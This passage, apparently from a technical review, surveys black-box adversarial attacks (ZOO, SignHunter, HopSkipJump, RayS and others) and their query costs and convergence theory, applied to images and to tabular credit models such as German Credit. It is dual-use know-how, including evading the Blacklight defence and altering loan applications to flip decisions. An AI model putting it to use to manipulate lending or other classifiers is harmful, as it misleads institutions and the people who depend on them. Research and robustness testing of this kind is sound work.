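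Measuring every slope is too expensive for large images. Inception-v3, an image classifier, takes 268,203 input values, so a single gradient would need 536,406 queries. ZOO therefore picks 128 inputs at random in each round, measures their slopes with 256 queries and updates only those inputs. For large images, it reduces the cost further:

- It optimises a small pattern of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, then enlarges the pattern to the size of the image. This leaves 3,072 numbers to adjust.
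- If progress stalls, it moves to patterns of 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128 pixels.
- In the larger patterns, it samples pixels more often in regions where recent changes were large, which tend to be near the main object.

The enlargement works because neighbouring pixels can change together. The features of a loan application have no such neighbours, so only the importance sampling applies directly. An attacker could measure a feature more often if it has recently changed a lot.

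### Small steps and whole swaps

ZOO estimates the gradient accurately, but the gradient is the wrong quantity to use on discrete inputs. In the two-feature example, the symmetric difference gives the same slopes as a backward pass, and therefore the same wrong ranking.

| Measurement at (0, 0) | Result for a | Result for b | Values queried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric difference, h = 0.0001 | −2 | −0.2 | 0.0001 and −0.0001 |
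| Symmetric difference, h = 1 | −2 | −0.2 | 1 and −1 |
| One-sided difference, step of 1 | −0.5 | −1.4 | 1 |

Only the one-sided difference with a full step gives the true effects of the swaps, and only it uses valid values. A larger h alone doesn't help, because the symmetric difference then averages the swap with a move to −1, which isn't a valid value. Adding half the second derivative to the slope corrects it here, giving −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 for a and −0.2 − 1.2 = −1.4 for b. But this correction is exact only for quadratic scores, and it takes three queries to predict an effect that the attacker can measure with one query and the known score at x. Search attacks such as DiscreteZOO query whole swaps for this reason.

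Small steps also limit who can carry out the attack. To measure the slope for owning a home, ZOO has to query the model with the housing entries [0, 0.0001, 1] and [0, −0.0001, 1]. A tester at the bank can enter these values directly, but an applicant filling in a form can't.

Gradient estimates can also vanish when inputs are at the ends of their range. Carlini and Wagner kept pixels between 0 and 1 by writing each as (1 + tanh w)/2 and optimising w, but the slope with respect to w approaches zero as the pixel approaches 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues had this problem on handwritten digits, where many pixels are fully black or white. They instead optimised the pixels directly and moved any that left the range back to its edge. Every one-hot column starts at 0 or 1, so an attack on tabular data would need the same remedy.

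### ZOO against the white-box attack

Chen and colleagues compared ZOO with the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST (handwritten digits of 784 pixels), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs with 3,072 values each) and ImageNet (large photographs, which Inception-v3 classified). Each cell in the table gives the white-box result first, then the result for ZOO with Adam.

| Images and goal | Attacks | Success | Mean L2 change | Minutes per attack |
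|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, any wrong class | 200 | 100% / 100% | 1.48 / 1.50 | 0.48 / 1.38 |
| MNIST, chosen class | 900 | 100% / 98.9% | 2.01 / 1.99 | 0.53 / 1.62 |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | 200 | 100% / 100% | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.20 / 3.43 |
| CIFAR-10, chosen class | 900 | 100% / 96.8% | 0.38 / 0.40 | 0.16 / 3.95 |
| ImageNet, any wrong class | 150 | 100% / 88.9% | 0.37 / 1.20 | not given / about 20 |

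On the small images, ZOO nearly matched the white-box attack in success and distortion but took 3 to 25 times as long. It did far better than attacks through a substitute model, which succeeded in 25% to 76% of cases when the goal was any wrong class and in 5% to 27% when the goal was a chosen one. This was strong evidence in 2017 that hiding a model's parameters does not protect it.

The running times understate the difference in queries, because a graphics processor evaluates many queries at once. On MNIST, the white-box attack took up to 1,000 gradient steps for each value of c, while ZOO took up to 3,000 rounds of 256 queries, or 768,000 queries. Both attacks tried up to nine values of c. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues stopped each attack after 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries. ZOO used two queries to measure each slope, so it measured 192,000 slopes, which they noted was fewer than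 the number of values in the image. However, ZOO was adjusting only 3,072 numbers, so it measured the slope for each about 60 times.

They also reported a much harder attack, which aimed to make Inception-v3 classify a photograph of a bagel as a grand piano. ZOO first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without importance sampling it took until round 17,403, and without the gradual enlargement of the pattern it had not succeeded by the 20,000-round limit. One image can't show how much these techniques help in general.

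### Random directions

Instead of changing one input at a time, an attacker can change all of them at once in a random direction. Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, give the common form of this estimator:

ĝ = (1/K) Σₖ [f(x + μuₖ) − f(x)] / μ · uₖ.

Each of the K directions uₖ is a list of random numbers, usually drawn from a normal distribution, and μ sets the size of the change. The estimate gains a component along uₖ if the loss rises in that direction, and along −uₖ if it falls. The method takes K + 1 queries regardless of the number of inputs.

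Random directions make the estimate noisy, because each measured change in the loss combines the effects of all the slopes. Suppose that the loss is linear near x and that there are n free inputs. An attacker who changes them one at a time recovers the gradient exactly with n + 1 queries. With K random directions, the estimate is correct on average, but its mean squared error is (n + 1)/K times the squared length of the gradient. At K = n, which takes the same n + 1 queries, the error is about as long as the gradient, and the estimate points roughly 45 degrees away from it. For a loan model with 28 free inputs, changing one input at a time gives the exact gradient in 29 queries, while random directions need about 290 to bring the mean squared error down to a tenth of the gradient's squared length.

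Measuring inputs one at a time has almost no advantage over random directions if the attacker can make only a few queries. Measuring K of the n inputs, chosen at random, captures K/n of the gradient's squared length on average, while measuring K random directions captures about K/(n + K + 1). For 28 inputs and three measurements, these shares are 11% and 9%. Measuring single inputs gives more erratic results, though. If one feature accounts for almost the whole gradient, three such measurements usually miss it, while three random directions always pick up some of its effect. Random directions therefore suit large images, where even one measurement per input would take too many queries. For a form with a few dozen free features, measuring them one at a time is usually better.

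Random directions also smooth out jumps. The estimator's average is the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the mean of f over random changes of size μ around x. Suppose a random forest's score falls by 0.2 when income reaches $50,000, and the applicant earns $42,000. ZOO's small step gives a slope of zero. Random changes with a standard deviation of $10,000 sometimes cross the threshold, so they give a slope of about −0.006 per $1,000. The smoothing also blurs the threshold, so the attacker needs further queries to find its exact position.

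### Reusing queries

An attack takes many small steps, and the scores it collected a few steps ago still contain information about the current slope. Qiu and colleagues use them in an algorithm called ZoAR. It keeps the results of the last N rounds of K queries and estimates

ĝ = 1/(NK − 1) Σ (y − b)/μ · u,

where the sum runs over all stored pairs of a direction u and its score y, and b is the average of the stored scores. This average replaces f(x) in the ordinary formula, so ZoAR doesn't need a separate query at x. It is also less noisy than a single score as a reference point.

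They tested ZoAR on a two-layer network that classifies MNIST digits, with K = 2 and N = 6, so each step used twelve scores but only two new queries. With an Adam-type update, the average number of steps to the first successful attack over five runs fell from 6,530 to 1,100, which they report as a 5.92-fold speed-up. The averaged reference point alone gave a twofold speed-up, and reusing queries provided the rest. With a different update rule that already reduces noise, the total speed-up was 2.72-fold. If the ordinary estimator makes an extra query at x at each step, as its formula implies, the 5.92-fold reduction in steps is closer to a ninefold reduction in queries. These results come from only one small model with continuous pixels.

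Old queries become misleading as the attack moves away from the points where it made them. Qiu and colleagues prove that ZoAR's estimate is on average the mean of the smoothed gradients at the last N points, rather than the gradient at the current point, and that the resulting bias grows with the step size. The bias matters little for steps of 0.01 in pixel brightness, but changing an input from renting to owning is a much bigger step and may make most of the stored scores useless.

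The theory behind ZoAR may be more useful for discrete inputs than the algorithm itself. Qiu and colleagues show that the random-direction estimator with normally distributed changes is a special case of REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the probabilities of actions using only their rewards. The actions may be discrete. In the two-feature example, suppose an attacker draws a and b as 0 or 1 with equal probability. For a, REINFORCE multiplies each score by +2 if a was 1 and by −2 if it was 0, then takes the average. The expected value is the mean score with a = 1 minus the mean score with a = 0, or −0.5, which is the true effect of the swap. Every query uses allowed values. This method is a zeroth-order version of the relaxation in the previous section, and it has the same noise problem as random directions because each score also depends on the draws for all the other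 features.

The same idea extends to second derivatives. ZoVH, the method in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (Qiu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), estimates the Hessian, the table of second derivatives for all pairs of inputs. It weights each stored score's difference from the average by the products of the entries in that score's random direction. It can reuse the queries the attacker has already made for the gradient, whereas measuring every pair separately takes a number of queries that grows with n². On synthetic functions and neural networks, its estimates had much smaller errors than older methods did.

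For an attack on categories, the Hessian entries for pairs of features matter most because they indicate whether two swaps reinforce or cancel each other, which slopes alone can't show. However, even 28 inputs have 406 distinct second derivatives, and a few dozen scores can't determine them all. ZoVH also smooths over continuous changes, so its entries describe the loss near x and not necessarily the effect of two complete swaps.

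### Estimating only the signs

FGSM uses only the sign of each slope, so an attacker can copy it without estimating the slopes' sizes. The attack can still work when some of the signs are wrong. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, took the true gradients of three image models, kept the signs for the 30% of inputs with the steepest slopes and set the rest at random. FGSM with these signs still caused misclassification in about 70% of cases.

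Their attack, SignHunter, looks for the signs by divide and conquer. It guesses every sign, moves each input by the full budget ε in the guessed direction and queries the loss. It then flips all the signs and keeps the change only if the loss doesn't fall. It does the same for each half of the inputs in turn, then each quarter, and so on down to single inputs. The following example has four inputs with slopes 0.5, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.1. If the loss is linear, its rise is ε times the sum in the third column.

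| Query | Signs tried | Sum of sign × slope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | + + + + | 0.5 | Kept |
| Flip all | − − − − | −0.5 | Undone |
| Flip first half | − − + + | −1.1 | Undone |
| Flip second half | + + − − | 1.1 | Kept |
| Flip input 1 | − + − − | 0.1 | Undone |
| Flip input 2 | + − − − | 0.5 | Undone |
| Flip input 3 | + + + − | 0.3 | Undone |
| Flip input 4 | + + − + | 1.3 | Kept |

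The final signs match those of the gradient, so the sum is as large as possible. Flipping a block of signs increases the sum when the slopes of the inputs it corrects add up to more, in absolute value, than the slopes of the inputs it makes wrong. Flipping the second half helped because correcting input 3 added more than making input 4 wrong took away, and the last query then corrected input 4. Each query also tests a complete candidate for the attack, so SignHunter can stop as soon as one succeeds.

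The procedure takes 2^⌈log₂ n + 1⌉ queries, which is between two and four times n. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that it is then at least as effective as FGSM. The proof relies on the effects of the inputs adding up, so that the best sign for one input doesn't depend on the others. In a later version of the paper, they state more carefully that the guarantee requires the measured change in loss to be a good approximation of the slope in that direction. This can fail if the loss curves a lot within the budget, because SignHunter moves every input by the full ε. The final signs may then differ from the gradient's, but they could also do more damage, because SignHunter chose them by comparing actual losses.

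Flipping the inputs one by one would recover all the signs with only n + 1 queries. SignHunter flips blocks of inputs instead, which takes more queries in total but can get many signs right early on. For 28 free inputs, its full procedure takes 64 queries and flipping one by one takes 29, so flipping blocks is worthwhile only if the attack is likely to succeed before the full procedure ends.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tested SignHunter on 1,000 images from each of the three collections, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. They compared it with NES, which averages random directions, and with Bandits, which also assumes that slopes are similar at neighbouring pixels and between successive steps. Each cell gives the failure rate and the mean number of queries for the successful attacks.

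| Images and distance limit | SignHunter | NES | Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ | 0%, 11 | 63%, 235 | 68%, 328 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 7%, 121 | 37%, 313 | 95%, 432 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 2%, 579 | 26%, 1,536 | 7%, 1,010 |
| MNIST, L2 | 4%, 1,064 | 63%, 361 | 59%, 673 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 21%, 692 | 67%, 497 | 39%, 1,202 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 23%, 1,986 | 42%, 1,394 | 11%, 1,636 |

The query averages leave out failures, so attacks that succeed only on easy images look more efficient than they are. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the averages for MNIST with an L∞ limit are 11 for SignHunter and about 6,400 for NES. With an L2 limit, SignHunter loses some of its advantage because it has to spread the perturbation equally over all the pixels, while the other attacks can concentrate it on a few. Under that limit, it did worse than Bandits on ImageNet. The competing attacks may also have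 had poor settings. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tuned them on an artificial loss function, and a 95% failure rate for Bandits on CIFAR-10 looks odd next to 7% on ImageNet.

Tests on models trained to resist attacks are more informative about the value of gradients. On one such CIFAR-10 network, SignHunter, a zeroth-order attack, reduced accuracy to 47.16% with at most 5,000 queries per image, while PGD reduced it to 45.71% with 200 gradient steps. On a similarly hardened MNIST network, SignHunter reduced accuracy to 91.47% with up to 5,000 queries, and PGD reduced it to 89.71% with 5,000 gradient steps. Both tests used 10,000 images. SignHunter came within two percentage points of PGD on both networks, but on CIFAR-10 it was allowed 25 queries for each of PGD's gradient steps.

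All these inputs were continuous, and Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly don't establish how well SignHunter would work on yes-or-no features. Such a feature can only change from its current value to the other one, so there is no sign to choose. An attacker could use the same blocks to decide which features to flip, but the guarantee wouldn't hold, because the effect of one flip can depend on the others, and flipping whole blocks could exceed a limit on the number of changes.

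### When the model returns only a label

With label-only access, small changes around an ordinary input all return the same label and so reveal nothing about the slopes. Only at the boundary between two classes do some changes alter the label and others not. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use this to estimate the gradient's direction. Their attack starts from an input that the model already misclassifies and repeats these steps:

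1. Search between the current point and the original input, halving the interval each time, until the point is very close to the boundary.
2. Query B small random changes around that point and calculate (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu)·u, where φ is +1 if the model gives a wrong class and −1 otherwise.
3. Move in the estimated direction, further into the wrong class, and then return to the boundary at a point closer to the original input.

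HopSkipJump estimates the gradient with the random-direction formula, but uses only the sign of the change in score. The earlier Boundary Attack discarded a random change if it led back to the correct class, while HopSkipJump uses those changes in its estimate too. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report that HopSkipJump needed far fewer queries than several earlier label-only attacks on images.

Reducing each score to one bit adds little noise if the other conditions are ideal. At a flat boundary with n inputs, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about B/(B + 1.57n), where 1 means perfect alignment. With full scores and random directions, it is about K/(K + n). An attack that sees only labels therefore needs about 1.57 times as many random queries to reach the same accuracy as one that sees full scores.

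Labels increase the number of queries mainly because the attacker can no longer measure the gradient exactly. With scores, 29 queries recover the exact gradient of a linear loss with 28 inputs. With labels and random directions, it takes about 400 queries to get an estimate whose squared cosine with the gradient is 0.9, which is an angle of 18 degrees. The attacker also has to return to the boundary by binary search before every estimate, and each halving of the interval takes a query. If the point is too far from the boundary, all B labels may be the same. If the changes to the input are too large, the curvature of the boundary distorts the estimate, and Chen, Jordan and Wainwright show that the size of the changes, δ, should shrink in proportion to 1/n.

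HopSkipJump fails on discrete inputs at its first step, the search for a point on the decision boundary. The midpoint between a mortgage, [0, 0, 1], and ownership, [0, 1, 0], is [0, 0.5, 0.5], which is not a valid category. If the attacker rounds it, the search can only return one of the two endpoints, so the attacker has no boundary point around which to make small changes. HopSkipJump is still usable for inputs such as a loan amount in dollars, where a one-dollar step is small enough. The attacker would also need a valid application that the model already misclassifies, and could perhaps take one from past data.

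Other label-only attacks search directly for signs. RayS considers directions in which every input moves up or down by the same amount, and looks for the one that reaches a wrong class at the shortest distance. Like SignHunter, it flips the signs of halves, quarters and smaller blocks, and keeps a flip if the distance falls. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity*, interpret such attacks as recovering the signs of the gradient. For example, suppose the score is linear and the original input is m points of score away from misclassification. The distance to the boundary along a sign vector s is then m/(s·g), so the shortest distance is along the vector with the largest s·g, which is the one FGSM uses.

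RayS uses many queries to measure these distances. A newer attack, ADBA, usually avoids this by testing two flips at the current distance. If only one still gives a wrong class, ADBA keeps that one. It shortens the distance to compare them only when both give a wrong class.

The theory doesn't guarantee that a few labels are enough. Liu and colleagues prove that among enough random sign vectors, at least one will probably align with the gradient to a given degree, but the number their theorem requires grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For 28 inputs, a cosine of 0.5 and 95% confidence, it is at least 3,300. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, even a cosine of 0.1 requires more than 60 trillion. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and practical attacks do much better by flipping the signs of blocks of inputs. However, Liu and colleagues point out that if equal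 blocks are used and a block contains inputs with opposite errors, flipping it corrects some signs but spoils others, and the gains cancel out.

Their own attack starts from a pattern derived from the image's frequencies, which takes no queries, and then flips regions that belong together in that pattern. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet and other photographs, it succeeded more often and with fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks, especially when the query limit was low. It also evaded Blacklight in every case. This defence looks for series of similar queries, such as the many nearly identical inputs that gradient estimation normally produces. Loan data have no such frequencies, and the order of the columns is arbitrary, so dividing them into equal blocks would mix unrelated features. An attacker could instead group features that are likely to push the score the same way, such as different kinds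 of debt.

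## How query cost and convergence depend on the number of free features

A zeroth-order attack does not need to measure the slope along fixed features, so the dimension d in results on its query count and convergence is the number of input columns it may change. One-hot encoding can make d several times the number of free features.

### Convergence for smooth losses

The attacker wants to lower a quantity f, such as the score z in the two-feature example. Most convergence theorems assume that f is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most a constant L times the distance moved. They guarantee an approximately stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero and small moves barely lower f. This point may not have the lowest value of f, because a neural network's score can have many local minima.

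After T steps of gradient descent with true gradients, the bound on the squared length of the gradient is proportional to 1/T. With gradients estimated from random directions, it is proportional to d/T. If f is itself random, for example because the attack samples from many inputs, the bounds are proportional to 1/√T and √d/√T. Liu and Chen (2018) list these rates in *Zeroth-Order Optimization and Its Application to Adversarial Machine Learning* and conclude that zeroth-order methods typically need more iterations than first-order methods by at most a factor that is a low-degree polynomial in d. Whether or not f is random, these rates mean that estimated gradients need d times as many steps for the same accuracy, because a single random direction captures on average only 1/d of the gradient's squared length.

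*On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* (Xia and Yuan, 2026) proves that, in the worst case, the number of queries needed to reach a gradient of length ε is at least proportional to d/ε² with exact scores, or d/ε⁴ with random losses. Existing algorithms achieve both bounds. With exact scores, the task takes on the order of 1/ε² steps even if the attacker has true gradients. An attacker who could learn the useful directions once, with about d queries, and then reuse them would need only about d + 1/ε² queries in total. The proof rules this out in general by constructing functions with about 1/ε² stages, each of which hides a new direction that the algorithm has to find from scratch. It requires d to be larger than a multiple of 1/ε², so it gives little information about accurate optimisation on a form with a few dozen columns.

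Attacks often use Adam-type updates, as ZOO does. *ZO-AdaMM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) analyses such a method with gradients estimated along random directions. Without constraints, the bound on the squared gradient length is proportional to d/√T + d²/T, compared with √d/√T + d/T for the same method with true gradients. The first term dominates for large T, so estimating the gradients makes the bound about √d times larger. The proof assumes that f is smooth and changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved.

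Constraints weaken the convergence guarantee. For a version of ZO-AdaMM without momentum, the bound becomes proportional to d/T + 1/b + d/q, where b is the number of sampled losses and q is the number of random directions per step. The last two terms don't shrink as T grows, so the attack gets only near a stationary point unless it also makes more queries per step.

Convergence also depends on how an attack returns to the allowed set. Suppose an attack starts at (0.5, 0.5) and tries to lower −2x₁ − x₂, while x₁ + x₂ may not exceed 1. A step that uses only the signs of the slopes raises both values equally. The nearest allowed point is then the starting point, so the attack never moves, although raising x₁ and lowering x₂ would help. PGD with sign steps can get stuck this way on any rule that limits a total. ZO-AdaMM gives steeper features more weight when it measures distance, so a step of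 0.03 from the same starting point ends at (0.51, 0.49).

The Frank–Wolfe attack by Chen and colleagues avoids this problem by never leaving the allowed set. At each step, it finds the point v in the set where the linear approximation of f is lowest, and moves part of the way there:

x ← x + γ(v − x), with γ between 0 and 1.

They measure convergence by the Frank–Wolfe gap,

max over x′ in the allowed set of −g · (x′ − x),

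which is the largest fall in f that the linear approximation predicts anywhere in the set. It is zero exactly at stationary points. If f is smooth and the set is convex and bounded, the smallest gap found in T steps is at most proportional to 1/√T. This holds with true gradients and, if the gradient at the zero input is bounded, with estimated ones.

The zeroth-order version matches the gradient-based version's convergence rate only because it makes more queries per step. For T steps and d free columns, the theorem uses Td random directions at each step, or T²d in total. With 48 free columns and 20 steps, that is 960 directions per step. Each direction takes two queries, so a step takes 1,920 queries, whereas measuring the slope along each column separately takes 96. Chen and colleagues found in experiments that 25 directions per step could be enough.

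Those experiments also give a rough idea of the dimension factor in practice. When the target was a chosen wrong class, the white-box version succeeded on every image, in an average of 3.3 steps for MNIST digits and 4.8 for ImageNet photographs. The zeroth-order version averaged about 1,130 queries on MNIST and 15,100 on ImageNet, with success rates of 99.9% and 98.4%. That is about 340 queries per white-box step on images with 784 values, and about 3,100 on images with 268,203 values. The number of queries grew with dimension, but much more slowly than d.

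One reason is that an attack can stop as soon as the model gives the wrong class, which may happen long before it converges. In the two-feature example, z = 1 − 2a + 1.5a² − 0.2b − 1.2b², and the attack succeeds when z is negative. At a = b = 0.49, z is −0.006, so the attack has succeeded, although the Frank–Wolfe gap is still 0.97 if both values may rise to 1. An attack can also converge without succeeding. If neither value may exceed 0.3, the gap is zero at a = b = 0.3, because both slopes are still negative but neither value can rise further. The attack fails there because z is still positive, at 0.367.

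### Reducing the dimension factor

An attacker can do better than the worst case if the gradient has some known structure. If only s of its d entries are non-zero, a few random measurements are enough to identify and estimate them. *A Zeroth-Order Block Coordinate Descent Algorithm for Huge-Scale Black-Box Optimization* (Cai, Lou and colleagues, 2021) does this with a number of queries proportional to s·log d, and its constant of proportionality was between 1 and 4. For an image with 268,203 values and 1,000 non-zero entries in the gradient, this means between 12,500 and 50,000 queries per gradient, instead of at least 268,204. Sparsity helps little on a short form. With 48 columns and five non-zero entries, the method takes between 19 and 77 queries, while measuring every entry with a one-sided difference takes 49.

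Researchers disagree about whether attack gradients are sparse. Cai and colleagues consider approximate sparsity a reasonable assumption for images, while the ZO-AdaMM paper cites evidence that the gradients are not sparse. Cai and colleagues' theorem requires exact sparsity at every input, and their convergence result also requires a convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

A second way to reduce the factor is to search a smaller space of m numbers, which replaces d by m. ZOO does this for images by searching over 32 × 32 patterns. Liu and Chen report that AutoZOOM, a later attack that also searches a smaller space and uses random directions, needed about 83% fewer queries than ZOO on the bagel photograph. However, the smaller space may contain no successful input. Chen and colleagues report that ZOO's attack on the bagel failed with its smallest patterns.

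The attacker may also have a prior, which is a guess at the gradient's direction. It can come from a substitute model or from the previous step. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, measure the slope along the prior and along q random directions at right angles to it and to each other. Let D be the squared cosine of the angle between the prior and the true gradient. The estimate then captures an expected share of

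D + (1 − D) · q/(d − 1)

of the gradient's squared length, compared with q/d for random directions alone. With d = 48 and six measured directions, random directions capture 12.5%. Replacing one of them with a prior 60 degrees away from the gradient raises the share to 33%, while a completely useless prior lowers it to 10.6%. A mediocre prior is thus worth trying, since it can gain far more than it can lose. Cheng and colleagues prove faster convergence from better estimates only for smooth convex functions.

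### Counting queries on the German Credit data

Fixed features reduce the dimension without excluding any input that the attacker could submit. A standard credit dataset shows how large this reduction can be. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) contains 1,000 applicants with 20 features, of which 7 are whole numbers and 13 are categories. The documentation lists 56 category codes, but two never occur in the data, according to KEEL's copy of the dataset, *German Credit data set*. One is for a vacation loan, which the documentation marks "does not exist?", and the other is for single women. Giving each of the remaining 54 codes its own column and adding the 7 whole-number features makes 61 columns.

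Suppose an applicant cannot change credit history (5 columns), personal status and sex (4), other debtors or guarantors (3) and age (1). This leaves 48 free columns. The table gives the number of queries for a two-sided difference in every free column, and the number of single swaps that stay within the values and ranges in KEEL's list.

| Count | All features free | Four features fixed |
|---|---|---|
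| Category columns | 54 | 42 |
| Whole-number columns | 7 | 6 |
| Queries for a two-sided gradient | 122 | 96 |
| Category swaps | 41 | 32 |
| Whole-number swaps, except loan amount | 134 | 78 |
| Loan-amount swaps | 18,174 | 18,174 |
| All single swaps | 18,349 | 18,284 |

For comparison, the count for a 299 × 299 colour photograph was 536,406 queries. If software creates a column for every documented code, the German Credit counts rise to 126 queries with all features free and 98 with four fixed. The attack could then also select the vacation loan category, for which the model has no training data.

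The swap counts are upper limits because they include swaps that break rules linking features. For example, one feature is the instalment rate as a percentage of disposable income, so a valid change to the loan amount or term may also require changing that rate.

Estimating the gradient for a category with k values takes 2k queries, while measuring its swaps directly takes only k − 1 if the score of the original input is known. For the 42 free category columns, the gradient takes 84 queries and the swaps take 32. All the single swaps take 110 queries, excluding those for the loan amount, the only feature with too many values to test one by one.

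Fixing features saves much less computation in a gradient-based attack than in a zeroth-order one. With 61 input columns, a single output and hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units, like those of the Lending Club network, a model needs 6,480 multiplications for a forward pass and another 6,480 for a backward pass to the input. Leaving out the slopes of the 13 fixed columns saves 13 × 64 = 832 multiplications, or 6% of the total, while the zeroth-order attack saves 21% of its queries. With only five free columns, the zeroth-order attack would need 10 queries instead of 122, a saving of 92%, but the gradient-based attack would save at most 28%. The saving is usually smaller in models with more layers, because the first layer is a smaller part of the work.

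### Small steps on discrete inputs and decision trees

The convergence theorems use very small difference steps. For ordinary zeroth-order descent with random losses, Liu and Chen give a step proportional to 1/(d√T), and ZO-AdaMM uses 1/√(dT). With d = 48 columns and T = 1,000 iterations, these formulas give about 0.0007 and 0.005, while changing a category moves a column by 1.

On a decision tree, a step this small will almost always give a slope of zero. The tree's output jumps at each split, so no number L limits how fast the gradient changes, and the smoothness theorems don't apply. A program that accepts only category names returns no output for a value such as 0.005.

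Many neural networks are not smooth, because they consist of linear pieces that meet at kinks. For these, weaker theorems guarantee a point where some average of the gradients within a distance r has a length of at most ε. Xia and Yuan list randomized algorithms that find such a point with a number of queries proportional to d/(rε³). *Joint Lower Bounds for Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization on Euclidean Balls* (2026) cites a proof by Kornowski that deterministic algorithms need a number of queries exponential in d. These theorems still assume that f has no jumps, so they do not apply to decision trees.

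Differences over a whole step avoid the problem. In the two-feature example, they were −0.5 for a and −1.4 for b, which ranks the swaps correctly. Cheng and colleagues show that a one-sided difference with step μ deviates from the slope by at most Lμ/2. In the direction of a, the second derivative is 3, so with μ = 1 the bound is 1.5, exactly the gap between the slope of −2 and the difference of −0.5. In the theorems, this gap is an error to eliminate by shrinking μ, but an attacker who makes whole swaps needs the difference itself.

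Categories leave no choice of step, but whole numbers with a wide range do. Suppose that a random forest's score follows a smooth curve in income to within an error σ, and that the curve's second derivative is at most H in size. A one-sided difference with step δ then misses the curve's slope by at most

Hδ/2 + 2σ/δ.

The first term comes from the curvature and the second from the forest's jumps. The sum is smallest at δ = 2√(σ/H), the step Cai and colleagues use for scores with bounded errors. If income is in units of $10,000 and both σ and H are 0.01, the best step is 2, or $20,000, and the estimated slope is accurate to within 0.02 per $10,000. With a step of one dollar, the estimate would usually be zero. If that dollar crossed a threshold where the score falls by 0.02, the estimate would be −200 per $10,000.

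The same formula applies to a service that rounds its probabilities to three decimals, where σ is 0.0005. For H = 1, the best step is about 0.045, or about 450 times ZOO's. An attacker who doesn't know σ and H can try several steps and look for a range in which the estimates agree.

With label-only access, any model's output is a step function, so attacks use the distance to the class boundary. *Less is More* (Garcia, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that the number of queries needed to estimate the gradient of this distance is again polynomial in d. Like HopSkipJump, this approach works for numeric features such as a loan amount, but not for categorical features.

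### Guarantees that do not need smoothness

On discrete inputs, an attack that accepts only improving single swaps eventually reaches a local optimum, an input that no single swap improves, because there are finitely many inputs and the attack never returns to an earlier one. This holds for any model with a fixed output for each input, including a random forest. To confirm that an input is a local optimum, the attacker has to test every swap, which takes up to 18,284 queries for a German Credit application, or 110 if the loan amount stays the same.

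In the two-feature example, such a search changes b and then a, and stops at (1, 1), the best of the four inputs. It works because the effects of the two swaps add up. With z = 1 + 0.3a + 0.3b − 2ab, the search gets stuck at (0, 0), because either swap alone raises the score to 1.3, even though both together would lower it to −0.4. The search gets stuck in the same way on a tree that changes its decision only when two features change together.

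Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, prove that choosing the best m replacements is NP-hard even for some convex classifiers, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The German Credit application's free categories have 576,000 combinations, and a tester could try them all on a small model, but adding the free whole numbers raises the total to about 92 trillion.

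A stronger guarantee is available if swaps have diminishing returns. Let F(S) be the highest score for the attacker's chosen class that is possible by changing only the features in the set S. F never falls when S grows, because the attacker can leave the extra features unchanged. It is submodular if adding a feature to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set inside it:

F(X ∪ {i}) − F(X) ≥ F(Y ∪ {i}) − F(Y) whenever X is part of Y and i is outside Y.

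In that case, a greedy search that always adds the feature with the largest gain achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain. For a limit of m features, the exact bound is 1 − (1 − 1/m)^m, which is 75% for two features and 70% for three. This doesn't guarantee a successful attack. If the score has to rise by 1 and the best three changes would raise it by 1.4, greedy search is only guaranteed to raise it by about 0.985.

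Each value of F is also a maximum over all combinations of replacements for the features in S. A search that keeps its earlier replacements and tries only new ones may underestimate this maximum, and the guarantee then no longer strictly applies.

Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified text classifiers. The first is a convolutional network, which applies filters to short windows of words and keeps each filter's highest value. The windows must not overlap, the weights on these values must be nonnegative, and the attack may consider only replacements that don't lower any filter's response. The network must also have no dropout, which randomly switches off units, and no final softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities. A softmax can break submodularity because equal gains in a score can produce growing gains in probability. In a two-class model, raising the difference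 between the scores from −3 to −2 adds 7 percentage points, and going from −2 to −1 adds another 15.

These conditions appear to be sufficient only if each window contains a single changeable feature. Suppose a filter's value is 0 in one window and at most 1.5 elsewhere in the text, and two swaps in that window would each raise its value by 1. Either swap alone leaves the maximum at 1.5, but both together raise it to 2, so the second swap gains more than the first.

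The second classifier is a recurrent network, which reads the words one at a time and updates a hidden state. It must have only one hidden unit, with positive weights on its previous state and on the output, and a non-decreasing, concave activation function. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero, is not concave across zero.

The models that Lei and colleagues attacked don't meet these conditions. Their convolutional network used dropout, and their recurrent one had 512 hidden units. They tested two attacks on the convolutional network that could change up to 20% of the words in a news article. A greedy search that used exact scores to change one word at a time succeeded on 28.4% of articles. A method that chose up to five words by gradient size and tested their replacements jointly succeeded on 45.4%. This suggests that combined effects matter in real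 text classifiers, although Lei and colleagues attribute part of the difference to dropout noise, which can hide a single word's effect.

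## Keeping the attacked input valid: masks, rounding, penalties and repair

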